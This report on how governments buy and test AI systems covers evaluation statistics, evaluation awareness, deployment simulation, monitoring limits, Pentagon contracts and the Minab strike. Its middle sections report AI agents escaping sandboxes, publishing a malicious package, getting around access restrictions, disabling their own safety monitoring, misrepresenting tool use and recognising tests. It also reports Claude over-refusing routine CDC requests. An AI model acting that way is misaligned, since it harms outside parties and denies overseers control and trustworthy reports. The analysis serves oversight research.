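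Vendors sometimes lack the information an agency wants. Many build on a large developer's model and access it over the internet, so they know no more about its training data than the agency does. Some used the FactSheet to say so and to state where their own responsibility ended. Vought likewise writes that in federal purchases, what an agency can learn through an intermediary depends on how willing the original developer is to cooperate.

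The researchers conclude that a FactSheet works better as the start of a conversation than as an assessment, and they advise the coalition not to base a quality certificate on the sheets alone. Even a vague answer can lead to good questions. For example, if a vendor writes, as one did, that it manages bias through "a mandatory human review process", an official could ask who the reviewers are, how many cases each one sees in an hour and how often they overrule the system. A city privacy specialist recalled a vendor that gave imperfect but honest answers because it "felt safe in the relationship".

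This is sensible advice, though a conversation has weaknesses too. Officials who are friendly with a vendor may find it harder to press an awkward point, and any official needs to know enough to recognise a bad answer.

### Who is there to read the answers?

Interviewees on both sides of the FactSheet study acknowledged that agencies may lack the expertise to interpret detailed technical answers. A finance specialist at one small city did not want such answers and asked only how the product would solve the problem.

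GAO found similar shortages in much larger organisations. It reviewed 13 AI acquisitions at the Pentagon, GSA and the Departments of Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs, and 44 contracts and agreements from 2018 to 2025. It chose the 13 for variety, so they do not represent federal purchasing as a whole. Officials at these four agencies and the Department of Commerce all reported the same six kinds of difficulty.

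| Difficulty | An example that officials gave GAO |
|---|---|
| Access to experts | The team buying a system to help assess veterans' benefit claims struggled to set criteria for choosing between vendors |
| Rights to data and intellectual property | FEMA could not share its damage model's outputs with state and federal partners, because it had not obtained the rights |
| Slow purchasing | Senior officials at Veterans Affairs said that contracts under the ordinary rules can take two years to award |
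| Requirements and contract terms | Standard security language at Veterans Affairs did not adequately protect veterans' information |
| Testing | GSA has to keep retesting leading models to see whether new versions justify their often much higher prices |
| Price | The Army rejected a licence at about $300,000 per combat vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year in total |

The shortage of experts makes several of the other difficulties worse. The benefits team's problem arose before it had chosen a vendor, when model cards and test scores should be most useful. Without people who know which errors matter, a team cannot say what evidence bidders should send, and it will probably get whatever they have already prepared. Officials at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said that a lack of data scientists and security specialists had delayed their work on an AI system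 that monitors networks for unusual activity. Longer model cards would be of little use to such teams without experts to read them.

Agencies could rely less on vendors' documents if they could read other agencies' documents. A city that has used a permit-reading tool for a year knows things about it that no FactSheet contains, and the FactSheet researchers suggest that governments share such experience directly. OMB wants federal agencies to do this through an online repository run by GSA. The four agencies in GAO's sample were not ready to contribute, because their policies did not require anyone to record lessons. Officials said they had been left to work out on their own how to buy AI. GAO recommended that all four agencies change their policies, and they agreed. The Department of Homeland Security planned to update its guidance by July 2026.

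### Would heavier duties drive suppliers away?

Vendors have resisted documentation rules for years. When OMB was preparing stricter rules under President Biden, the US Chamber of Commerce argued that the government should not request any specific training data from vendors. The software company Palantir warned against "rigid documentation instruments". Instead, vendors generally offered scorecards that describe a model's data and methods without revealing trade secrets. Cari Miller, a specialist in AI purchasing, told Gizmodo that these were "not a bad starting point, but only a starting point".

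The argument returned in August 2026 over GSA's draft clause, which covered much more than documents. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the clause completely and that some companies warned they might look for government work outside GSA's contracts. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, whose members make a significant share of all sales through those contracts, predicted a "chilling effect" in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) and argued that contractors can answer only for what they control.

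Suppliers are right that a reseller cannot hand over a developer's training records, and requiring them will lead to either boilerplate answers or fewer resellers. Secrecy is a weaker objection. It justifies keeping sensitive answers out of a public registry, but an agency can still read them in a confidential annex or have an outside auditor review them.

The claim about deterrence is the hardest to judge. The companies making it would benefit from lighter rules, and they were also objecting to the draft's terms on neutrality and open models. The FactSheet study cannot settle it, because vendors deterred by the questions would not have filled in a sheet. One vendor that did fill one in said that sharing more with state and local governments had brought better opportunities.

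GSA made several concessions before issuing the final clause. It removed most of the language about "unbiased AI principles", but contractors must still provide documentation and testing methods on request (Will, 2026, *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*). The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, saw many improvements but still thought parts of the clause could keep technology companies out. The clause became mandatory only on 19 October 2026, so it is too early to know whether any will leave.

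Vendors' objections are weakest when an agency asks for their own test results. A vendor can report the score, the number of cases and how it marked them without exposing its code or anyone else's training data. A small firm that has never run such tests would have to pay for them, so some firms might not bid. An agency buying a tool for benefit decisions may be willing to lose those bidders.

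## What do tests before deployment show about situations nobody foresaw?

A vendor willing to share its test results might tell the benefits agency that its tool summarised 1,000 old claim files and never left out a diagnosis. Simple statistics show how much the agency can conclude from that.

### A thousand clean trials

If a tool fails on a proportion p of files, its chance of processing n independent files without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians usually find the failure rate at which this chance is 5%, and rule out anything higher with 95% confidence. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives a limit of about 3/n, which is 0.3% for 1,000 files. A tool that processes all 1,000 without a failure may be flawless, but it could also fail about 300 times in 100,000 uses.

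The lower the failure rate a vendor wants to demonstrate, the more trials it needs. To show a rate below one in 100,000 uses, it would need about 300,000 trials without a failure. An experienced caseworker who took ten minutes to mark each summary would need nearly 30 years, working full time, to mark them all.

The trials also have to be independent. If the vendor made its 1,000 files by changing the names and dates in 20 originals, the test may be little more informative than 20 trials, and the limit rises to about 14%.

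Most importantly, the files in the test have to resemble the files in use. Suppose 5% of real claim files include a letter translated from another language, none of the test files did, and the tool fails on 20% of such files. In 100,000 uses, the tool will fail on 1,000 of the 5,000 files with translated letters, which is more than three times the limit the test seemed to set for all uses. Because the clean trials contain no information about these files, an agency that knew only that 5% of its files were of an untested kind could not rule out failure on every one of them. Its limit for 100,000 uses would therefore be about 5,300 failures.

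Once somebody thinks of the translated letters, testing 14 files that contain them gives a 96% chance of finding at least one failure. The agency could also find the fault by luck if it drew its 1,000 test files at random from current work, because about 50 would contain translated letters and the tool would fail on about ten of those. Neither method works for a kind of file that does not exist yet.

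### A new setting at the CDC

In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), a mild version of this problem. Anthropic had built that version's protections for the general public. A question about how an infection spreads, for example, might look worrying from an anonymous user but is routine for an epidemiologist. A developer's safety test could count a refusal of such a question as a success, even though a public health agency needs the tool to answer it.

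This was a failure of competence, and nobody seems to have acted in bad faith. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no sign in the record that the CDC thought the limits were malicious or even negligent, or that it was unhappy with how Anthropic resolved the matter. Government lawyers still cited the incident repeatedly when they defended the Pentagon's later decision to treat Anthropic as a security risk. The CDC could at least see the problem, because a refusal is obvious to the person who typed the prompt. A caseworker reading a fluent summary may not notice that a diagnosis is missing.

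A model's use can also drift away from what was tested even when the customer stays the same. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in conversations with OpenAI's ChatGPT. The rate of a typical kind changed more while one model was in use than it did between that model and its successor. Some of this change may have come from OpenAI's updates to system prompts and other settings. An agency's integrator makes similar updates.

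### Surprises for the developers

Developers know their models better than any customer does, but in 2026 the models repeatedly surprised even them. Many of the surprises involved agents, models that use software tools to carry out long tasks with little supervision. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The outside evaluator METR later investigated the intrusion. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic responded by reviewing 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which Claude had reached the open internet.

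A fourth incident turned up in August, among runs that the first search had missed. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. In all four incidents, Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises built by one outside partner. The instructions stated that Claude had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public library that programmers around the world use, and 15 outside systems installed it.

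Anthropic acknowledged that its tests before release had not warned it of misbehaviour this severe. It had never run a cybersecurity exercise that both gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real and had no solution within the permitted scope. It has since added one to its tests, but expects that other gaps remain.

Anthropic had a complete record of each run but still had trouble explaining what had happened. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude had written in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. After further experiments, Anthropic concluded that this reasoning had been biased. The models had tended to dismiss good evidence that the systems were real when accepting it would have interfered with finishing the task.

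Something similar happened at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI gave Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise with internet access deliberately switched on. In nine of 43 runs (21%), the model went beyond the scope of the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The 20% failure rate in the example of the translated letters is therefore plausible for an unfamiliar situation. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. It resumed most testing at the end of September with tighter internet controls and live monitoring, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

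In these incidents, the developer was looking for dangerous behaviour and still did not predict what its models would do when one detail of the setting was wrong. The incidents don't give a failure rate for a benefits tool, because the testers had switched off safeguards that ordinary customers get and had told the models to attack something. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use.

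Some milder cases were closer to office work. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and working around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token. In other cases, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server or got around the limits of one of its own tools. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies, so a model could affect a government body that had not bought it. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and notified each agency.

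OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (October 2026). One agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June. The government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). On 20 October, OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. OpenAI thought this might be harmless over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation, ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026).

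An agency can't turn these counts into failure rates without knowing how many tasks the agents completed. It should also hesitate to prefer a developer that has published no cases, since that developer may not have looked as hard.

### When a model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can spoil even a test that closely matches real use. Researchers can often detect it because current models usually write out their reasoning before they act. Evaluation awareness was rare in early 2025. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports figures of 1–2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7, a model from that period, and 20.6% for later experimental models.

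AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports the highest figure. AISI tested a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release in November, and in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended.

Suppose a model completes 1,000 trials without a failure but mentions in 960 of them that it might be in a test. If suspicion makes the model more careful, only the other 40 trials show how it behaves when it suspects nothing. Forty trials without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 7%, compared with 0.3% for all 1,000. Even the 7% limit may be too low, because a model can recognise a test without writing so. But a model may also mention the possibility without changing its behaviour, in which case the 0.3% limit still holds.

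Other published figures differ widely, partly because researchers count different things. Williams and colleagues measured awareness in OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in three ways, two of which are in the table below. The news site Forkast reported results for two later OpenAI models. Apollo Research, a testing organisation, had examined at least one of them.

| Model and setting | What the researchers counted | Share |
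|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 before release (AISI) | Model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation | 96% |
| An early version of GPT-5.5 (Forkast) | Written reasoning showed awareness of an alignment evaluation | 43% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (Forkast) | The same | 16% |
| GPT-5.2 in tests for scheming (Williams and colleagues) | The same | 27% |
| GPT-5.2 in real conversations (Williams and colleagues) | The same | 0.02% |
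| GPT-5.2 in six groups of standard tests (Williams and colleagues) | A separate copy of the model, when asked, classified the transcript as a test | 99–100% |
| GPT-5.2 in real conversations (Williams and colleagues) | The same | 5% |

The fact that a model rarely says it is being tested doesn't prove that the test is realistic. GPT-5.2 never mentioned an alignment evaluation during some of the standard tests, but when asked, a copy of it could identify nearly all of them as tests, largely from obvious features such as exam-style questions.

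Evidence is mixed on how a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. Hobbhahn found that covert harmful behaviour increased when this awareness was removed and decreased when it was added, which would make test results look too good. But in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found the opposite gap at OpenAI. All six models did worse in safety tests than in similar decisions in real use, in which an agent on a long task meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle.

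Hsu and Arnesen explain the gap between tests and real use by what a model thinks the test is for. When they told an agent only that it was in an evaluation, its performance did not change significantly. Telling it the test's true purpose moved the results substantially in one direction, and telling it a false purpose moved them in the other. An agent might push past a warning because it assumes the test is measuring persistence. The models that most often stated a wrong purpose also had the largest gaps between tests and real use.

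An agency can't correct a developer's score by marking it down a fixed amount, because it doesn't know whether the score is too high or too low. Anthropic had the same difficulty when it rebuilt the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs of one exercise, and two newer models did so in roughly 30%. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. Because this was true, Anthropic could not tell whether they would avoid harmful actions on a real network.

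### Tests made from real conversations

A better test looks like ordinary work because it consists of ordinary work. AISI has built a realistic imitation of a coding agent's job inside an AI company, and found that models considered the possibility that they were being tested much less often there than in a widely used test framework.

Williams and colleagues took the idea further with a method they call deployment simulation. They remove identifying details from real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the unreleased model write the next reply. An automated grader then checks the replies for known kinds of misbehaviour, and a separate audit looks for new kinds. After release, the researchers run the same checks on real conversations with the new model to see whether their forecasts from the simulation were right.

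They tried this on four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, using about 1.3 million conversations. When the real rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 12 of 13 comparisons. OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts did so in seven, little better than chance. With so few comparisons, the simulation's long-run success rate could plausibly be as low as 64%. Still, the result suggests that prompts chosen because they cause trouble, which many developers' reports rely on heavily, are useful for finding faults but a poor guide to how often those faults occur.

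The copy of GPT-5.2 that recognised nearly every standard test classified simulated conversations as tests about as rarely as it did real conversations (5.1% compared with 5.4%).

OpenAI's estimates of how often a behavior would occur in deployment were usually within a factor of two to five of the actual rate, but the largest error was about 21-fold. Some models had used a web browsing tool as a calculator while behaving as if they had searched for something. OpenAI predicted that GPT-5.4 would do this 1.7 times in every 100,000 replies, and the actual figure was 35.2. The error came mainly from a mismatch between the simulated environment and the live one. With a perfect copy of the live environment, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. OpenAI was evaluating its own method, although it fixed its GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the results.

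The method has a mixed record on faults that nobody foresaw. The misuse of the browsing tool was new when it appeared with GPT-5.1, and the audit would have found it before release. But the researchers showed this only in hindsight, and only for a single, fairly common fault. They point out that a simulation of one million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million. The chance of the failure appearing at all would be less than 10%.

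For an agency, the main weakness is where the conversations come from. Williams and colleagues left out business accounts, conversations with attached files, and traffic from other companies' software that connects to OpenAI's models. The caseworkers' tool would probably be in at least one of these groups. A simulation based on the public's requests for recipes and homework help might show little about how the model handles a 200-page claim file. OpenAI could fill this gap only with the agency's own records, which is one reason to test a system in the agency's own setting.

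Agents are harder to simulate because their actions have consequences. If a model asks to delete a file, the simulation has to supply a believable response without deleting anything. Williams and colleagues used a second model to invent the responses and gave it a copy of the relevant code and a database of past responses. Another model did no better than chance at telling real sessions from simulated ones. This worked for coding by OpenAI's employees, where the company had the full state of the code. Simulating an agent's work in an agency's case management system would require reconstructing that system in a similar way.

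Outsiders can use the method, but less accurately. With WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average forecast was wrong by a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models was better in about 64% of comparisons.

### Claims that the evidence can support

A developer with evidence of this quality can reasonably claim that a new model misbehaves less often than the old one in familiar kinds of use. It can also estimate how common a known fault will be, if the buyer treats the figure as rough. Ordinary tests are enough for some other claims. One success shows that a model can do a task, and testing a safeguard against known attacks can show that it stops those attacks. The agency can support a claim about routine accuracy by testing the tool on a random sample of recent files.

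None of these methods can establish that a system will not cause serious harm. They can't rule out failures too rare to show up reliably in the number of trials run, and they give little information about tasks, tools or users unlike those in the sample. A developer could honestly say that its tool left out no diagnoses in 1,000 ordinary files, but it would have much less basis for promising the same during a flood, when thousands of hurried claims arrive on a new form.

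Observing a system in use can fill some of these gaps. Williams and colleagues compared their simulation with the simplest forecast, that each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as it was with the previous model. The simulation did no better than this forecast overall, though it usually did better where rates had changed a lot. Good records of how a system has behaved are therefore a strong guide to how a similar system will behave in the same job.

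Use also reveals faults that a short test can't. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes an earlier Anthropic model whose most concerning behaviour emerged only after a 24-hour review had cleared the way for wider use inside the company, while staff were using it under monitoring. The institute concludes that testing before deployment is still necessary but that control should depend more on gradual release, live monitoring and repeated authorisation. Developers already combine these approaches to some extent. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and deliberate attempts to expose bad behaviour.

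Monitoring can fail too. Anthropic tested its monitors on records of its three main incidents. Its new live blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour, but another monitor, which reviews a model's written reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to treat the surroundings as simulated. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

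Monitoring a system in use also exposes people to its faults. Suppose the caseworkers' tool leaves out a diagnosis in one file in 10,000. A test on 1,000 files would have about a 90% chance of missing the fault. An agency that handles 2,000 files a week would have about one such omission every five weeks, but would learn of it only if a caseworker compared the summary with the file or a claimant appealed.

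## What can a developer see once an agency is using its system?

A caseworker who spots a missing diagnosis can correct that summary, but correcting the model is up to the developer, which first has to learn of the fault. How much the developer learns depends on who runs the model and what the contract lets it see. The August 2026 order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon describes one such arrangement in unusual detail, based on technical facts that neither side disputed.

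### A fixed model on other people's computers

US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a group of models Anthropic makes for national security customers, on platforms belonging to Anthropic's partners. Anthropic supplies the model to the Pentagon or to a main contractor, and its role in deployment ends there. It cannot read the Pentagon's prompts, alter a deployed model or switch it off. It can only supply a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before approving it for operations.

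The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can sometimes intervene during use. Claude Gov has only a limited monitor, which records risk scores for prompts but cannot block anything or affect the model's answers. Anthropic has no access to the scores.

Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than its commercial one. It allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Since both bans were only promises, Anthropic would probably have learned of a violation only from a leak or an admission.

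Anthropic therefore depends on what its customers choose to report. It told the district court that, apart from the dispute over restrictions, it had "only ever received positive feedback" from government customers about Claude's performance. This is weak evidence that Claude performs well, because agencies often fail to record what goes wrong with their AI, and an officer who sees Claude fail at a classified task may have no permitted way to tell Anthropic.

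A developer can also ask how its system is being used, but the government may hold the question against it. An Anthropic executive commented on a military operation to a vendor whose software supports such operations, and the Pentagon took the comment as questioning whether Claude should have been involved. The government's record does not show whether the executive doubted Claude's ability, the legality of the operation or something else. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, assured the Pentagon that the company had no objection. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, still listed the questioning among the reasons for treating Anthropic as a security risk.

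### What OpenAI and Google agreed to

OpenAI reached a deal with the Pentagon for classified work on 27 February 2026, the day the Pentagon broke with Anthropic. OpenAI published part of the contract the next day. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) lists three forbidden uses: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The contract otherwise permits "all lawful purposes".

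OpenAI argues that it can enforce these limits better than a developer that relies on a usage policy. Its models run only in the cloud, never on "edge" devices such as a computer aboard a drone. OpenAI keeps "full discretion" over its safeguards, including classifiers, which are programs that sort prompts or answers into categories such as permitted and suspicious. It can update the classifiers while the service is running. Engineers with security clearances work alongside government staff, and cleared safety researchers are also involved. OpenAI claims that this design lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its limits, and it could end the contract if the government broke the terms.

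On 2 March OpenAI added wording that bars deliberate tracking of Americans, including with personal data bought from commercial sources. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement.

Google extended its own Pentagon contract to classified networks in late April, and The Information, a technology news site, obtained details of the terms. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reports that Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, whereas OpenAI had kept control of its own. The contract states that the system should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But it gives Google no right to "control or veto" lawful operational decisions, according to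 9to5Google. Google, quoted by PYMNTS, publicly defended offering its commercial models through an API (a connection that lets other software send requests to a model), "including on Google infrastructure", as a responsible approach.

| Arrangement | Safeguards during use | What the developer can do during use |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial Claude | Detect harmful activity in real time | Intervene in some cases through the safeguards |
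| Claude Gov | Record risk scores that Anthropic cannot see | Respond to feedback; it cannot read prompts, alter the model or shut it down |
| OpenAI's classified service | OpenAI runs them and decides what they are | Update classifiers, send cleared staff, end the contract if the government breaks it |
| Google's classified service | Google must help adjust them at the government's request | Google has no veto over lawful operational decisions, and its view of prompts is not public |

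In May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies for lawful operational use on its classified networks. GovWin's *The Latest Federal AI Developments Impacting Contractors* (2026) lists OpenAI, Google and SpaceX among them, but not Anthropic.

### Are the safeguards for show?

In a memo to staff on 27 February, which The Information later published, Amodei called the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal "safety theater" and described much of what OpenAI and the Pentagon were saying as lies. Amodei was writing about a rival, hours after losing a customer to it. OpenAI published its case for its safeguards before the memo came out, so that case does not answer the charge directly. It does include the criticism that other developers had reduced their guardrails for national security work and relied mainly on usage policies, which is a fair description of Claude Gov.

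A classifier can enforce a limit only if violations show up in the text it reads. Suppose an analyst pastes in 500 phone locations and asks which phones were in the same place at the same time. The request would look much the same whether the phones belonged to foreign soldiers or American protesters, and whether or not a court had approved the search. The ban on directing autonomous weapons raises a similar problem, because the text does not show whether an officer will study the model's recommendation for an hour or approve it at a glance.

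OpenAI's cleared staff could look into suspicious cases, but they would have to read a lot of lawful secret work. If ten out of a million prompts broke the rules, a classifier that catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of everything else would flag nine violations and about 10,000 permitted prompts. Staff would read more than 1,100 flagged prompts for each violation they found. OpenAI could set the classifier to flag fewer prompts, but it would then miss more violations.

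The cloud-only rule is a stronger safeguard against the use of OpenAI's models in drones that have to keep working after losing their radio link. Such drones need a model on board, and OpenAI is not supplying one. The rule does less to prevent software in a data centre from choosing targets and sending them to weapons elsewhere. To prevent that, OpenAI has to rely on its monitoring and on a contract clause that applies only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control.

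eWeek's *Google's New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over 'Irreparable Damage'* reports that critics call the deal's guardrails largely symbolic. A filter is a poor check on a customer who can have it adjusted. But agencies can have good reason to want adjustments, since a filter designed for the public may obstruct legitimate work, as the CDC found.

Google has more control over which projects it joins. According to Tom's Hardware, the company withdrew in February from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms, after an internal ethics review. A developer can make that kind of decision without seeing any prompts. Google's employees have less influence over such decisions than they once did. In 2018 their protests led Google to give up its work on Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that first applied AI to drone footage. In 2026 close to 600 employees signed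 a letter against the classified deal, but Google's leaders went ahead with it, according to Fortune (2026).

### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, a missile destroyed much of the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. Other counts differ, with Iranian state media reporting 182 deaths. The Pentagon had not publicly accepted responsibility by June, but US officials have told several news organisations that American forces were involved.

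US Central Command, which ran the American campaign, was using Palantir's Maven Smart System, a successor to the early Maven work. Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said in March that Maven also identifies the unit best placed to strike a target and proposes how to attack, including which munitions to use.

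Claude reportedly ran inside Maven. The day before the strike, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, but he had allowed the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Accounts of what Claude did in Maven vary. According to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), it scanned and summarised documents. *Anthropic CEO Doesn't Know If Claude Used in Iran School Strike* (Manson and Chang, 2026) reports that Claude and other AI tools helped to generate "points of interest" and speed up operations.

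Manson and Chang's article draws on a June interview in which Chang asked Amodei whether Claude had played a part in the strike. Amodei replied, "we don't know exactly how these models were used". He still maintained that the use had not violated Anthropic's policies, because a human makes the final decision, and added, "I think the principle that was obeyed here". The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026) objects that someone who doesn't know how the military used the model cannot know whether the principle was obeyed.

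The objection is sound. Amodei may have had good general reasons to believe that American officers approve each strike, but that is different from having evidence about this one. David Petraeus, a retired US general, also said only that he believed a human had made the final call, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

Even proof that an officer approved the strike would not show how carefully anyone had checked the target. American forces hit about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 by 6 April. These figures alone do not establish that human review became a "rubber stamp", as critics infer. Spending half an hour on each of 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, which 21 people working around the clock could manage in a day, and officers had chosen many of the targets long before. To settle the question, an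 outsider would need to know how many people reviewed the targets, how long they took and how often they rejected one.

### What went wrong with the target?

Most accounts trace the error to old information. Chennamkulath (2026) explains in *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* that the school stood on or beside a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and that the site had changed but the military's record of it was out of date. Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, blamed human analysts. They said the compound had probably been on a target list the United States had compiled over decades. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and Iranian business listings included the school. According to The Decoder, the Los Angeles Times reported that the military also missed a note identifying the site as a school.

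Later reports describe a larger role for AI. EconoTimes cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the school site as a target. According to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026), Pentagon investigators found that both outdated intelligence and AI-assisted targeting had contributed. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

These accounts may be compatible. If analysts had left an outdated entry in the database, Maven could have recommended the site while working as Palantir designed it. Whether that counts as a software fault depends on whether a targeting system should check its own data, for instance against public maps. Some targeting experts now want such a check, according to The Decoder.

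The Pentagon could clear up much of this by releasing its investigators' findings. Investigators submitted them to Central Command in April, according to Egypt Independent, about two months before Amodei said he did not know what Claude had done. An official attributed the later delay to failures that went back years and needed further examination. In July, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported that members of Congress wanted the findings made public. The Pentagon had still not released them by 26 November.

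Even if Anthropic could have read the prompts, it might not have discovered an error. The public does not know whether Claude handled a file on the compound, but suppose an officer had asked it to summarise one. If the file described only a naval base, an accurate summary would have done the same, and Anthropic would have seen nothing wrong in the log. If the file had contained the note about the school and Claude had left it out, the log would have held evidence of a serious failure, of the same kind as the caseworker's missing diagnosis. But someone would have had to compare the summary with the file to notice, and until news of the strike came in, nobody would have had much reason to pick that summary out of thousands.

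To learn from failures like this, a developer needs to know what the model wrote and what happened afterwards. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies in "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". Lewis added that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so they do not get them. A developer who knew how the error had happened could offer such a feature without being asked.

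### Secrecy and leverage

The Pentagon has good reasons to keep developers from seeing its prompts. A week of questions about one stretch of coastline could give away plans for an invasion. Even a count of prompts might reveal that something was about to happen, if analysts in one command suddenly doubled their use. Every developer employee who can see this information is someone a foreign intelligence service might recruit, and every copy is another target for hackers.

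The other worry is that a developer who can both see an operation and switch off the model could try to stop the operation. In his memo of 2 March, which gave the Pentagon's reasons for calling Anthropic a supply-chain risk, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. The government has since backed away from the claim that Anthropic could reach a deployed model.

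Michael also wrote that Anthropic had demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Michael later traced this claim to a December 2025 meeting where, by Michael's account, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the two bans. The district court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought operational restrictions beyond its usage policy. Anthropic may have meant the offer as flexibility, but an officer would understandably dislike having to tell a private company about an operation and give it a chance to refuse.

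By OpenAI's account, the Pentagon gave it more technical power than Anthropic ever had. OpenAI runs its own safeguards on a live service and can change its classifiers during a war, while Anthropic could do nothing to a model it had delivered. If the Pentagon's main concern were a developer's ability to interfere, Claude Gov would have been the safer purchase. By the summer, the government was relying instead on its distrust of Anthropic and the possibility that the company could secretly alter a model before delivering it. Careful testing might catch such a change, but hiding prompts from the developer does not prevent it.

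An agency can also reduce a developer's leverage by having other vendors available. Stanley called avoiding dependence on a single vendor a priority when Google signed its deal, and with eight companies on its classified networks, the Pentagon risks less by letting one of them see more. Switching has a drawback, since a replacement model will make different mistakes and staff will have to learn what they are.

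Keeping the developer out also makes the model's failures harder to find. OpenAI's best forecasts of misbehaviour came from recent records of real use. Anthropic has no such records for Claude Gov, so it has to train the next version with little idea of how the last one failed. Only the Pentagon has the records, so it has to look for the failures itself. Amodei accepts part of this arrangement, telling Chang that "you basically have to leave policy in the hands of the military decision makers". But a developer can do that and still want to know when its model has dropped a line from a file.

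The two sides could share information about faults without giving the developer power to interfere. Claude Gov's monitor already records risk scores and cannot block anything. The Pentagon could send Anthropic monthly totals of those scores, or of errors logged by its own staff. Totals would show that something was wrong, but not what. To help Anthropic find the fault, a cleared engineer could study the original case and write an unclassified imitation that triggers the same fault, perhaps a file about an invented warehouse with a note on page 40 that the model leaves out. This would take time, and some faults probably wouldn't occur in the imitation.

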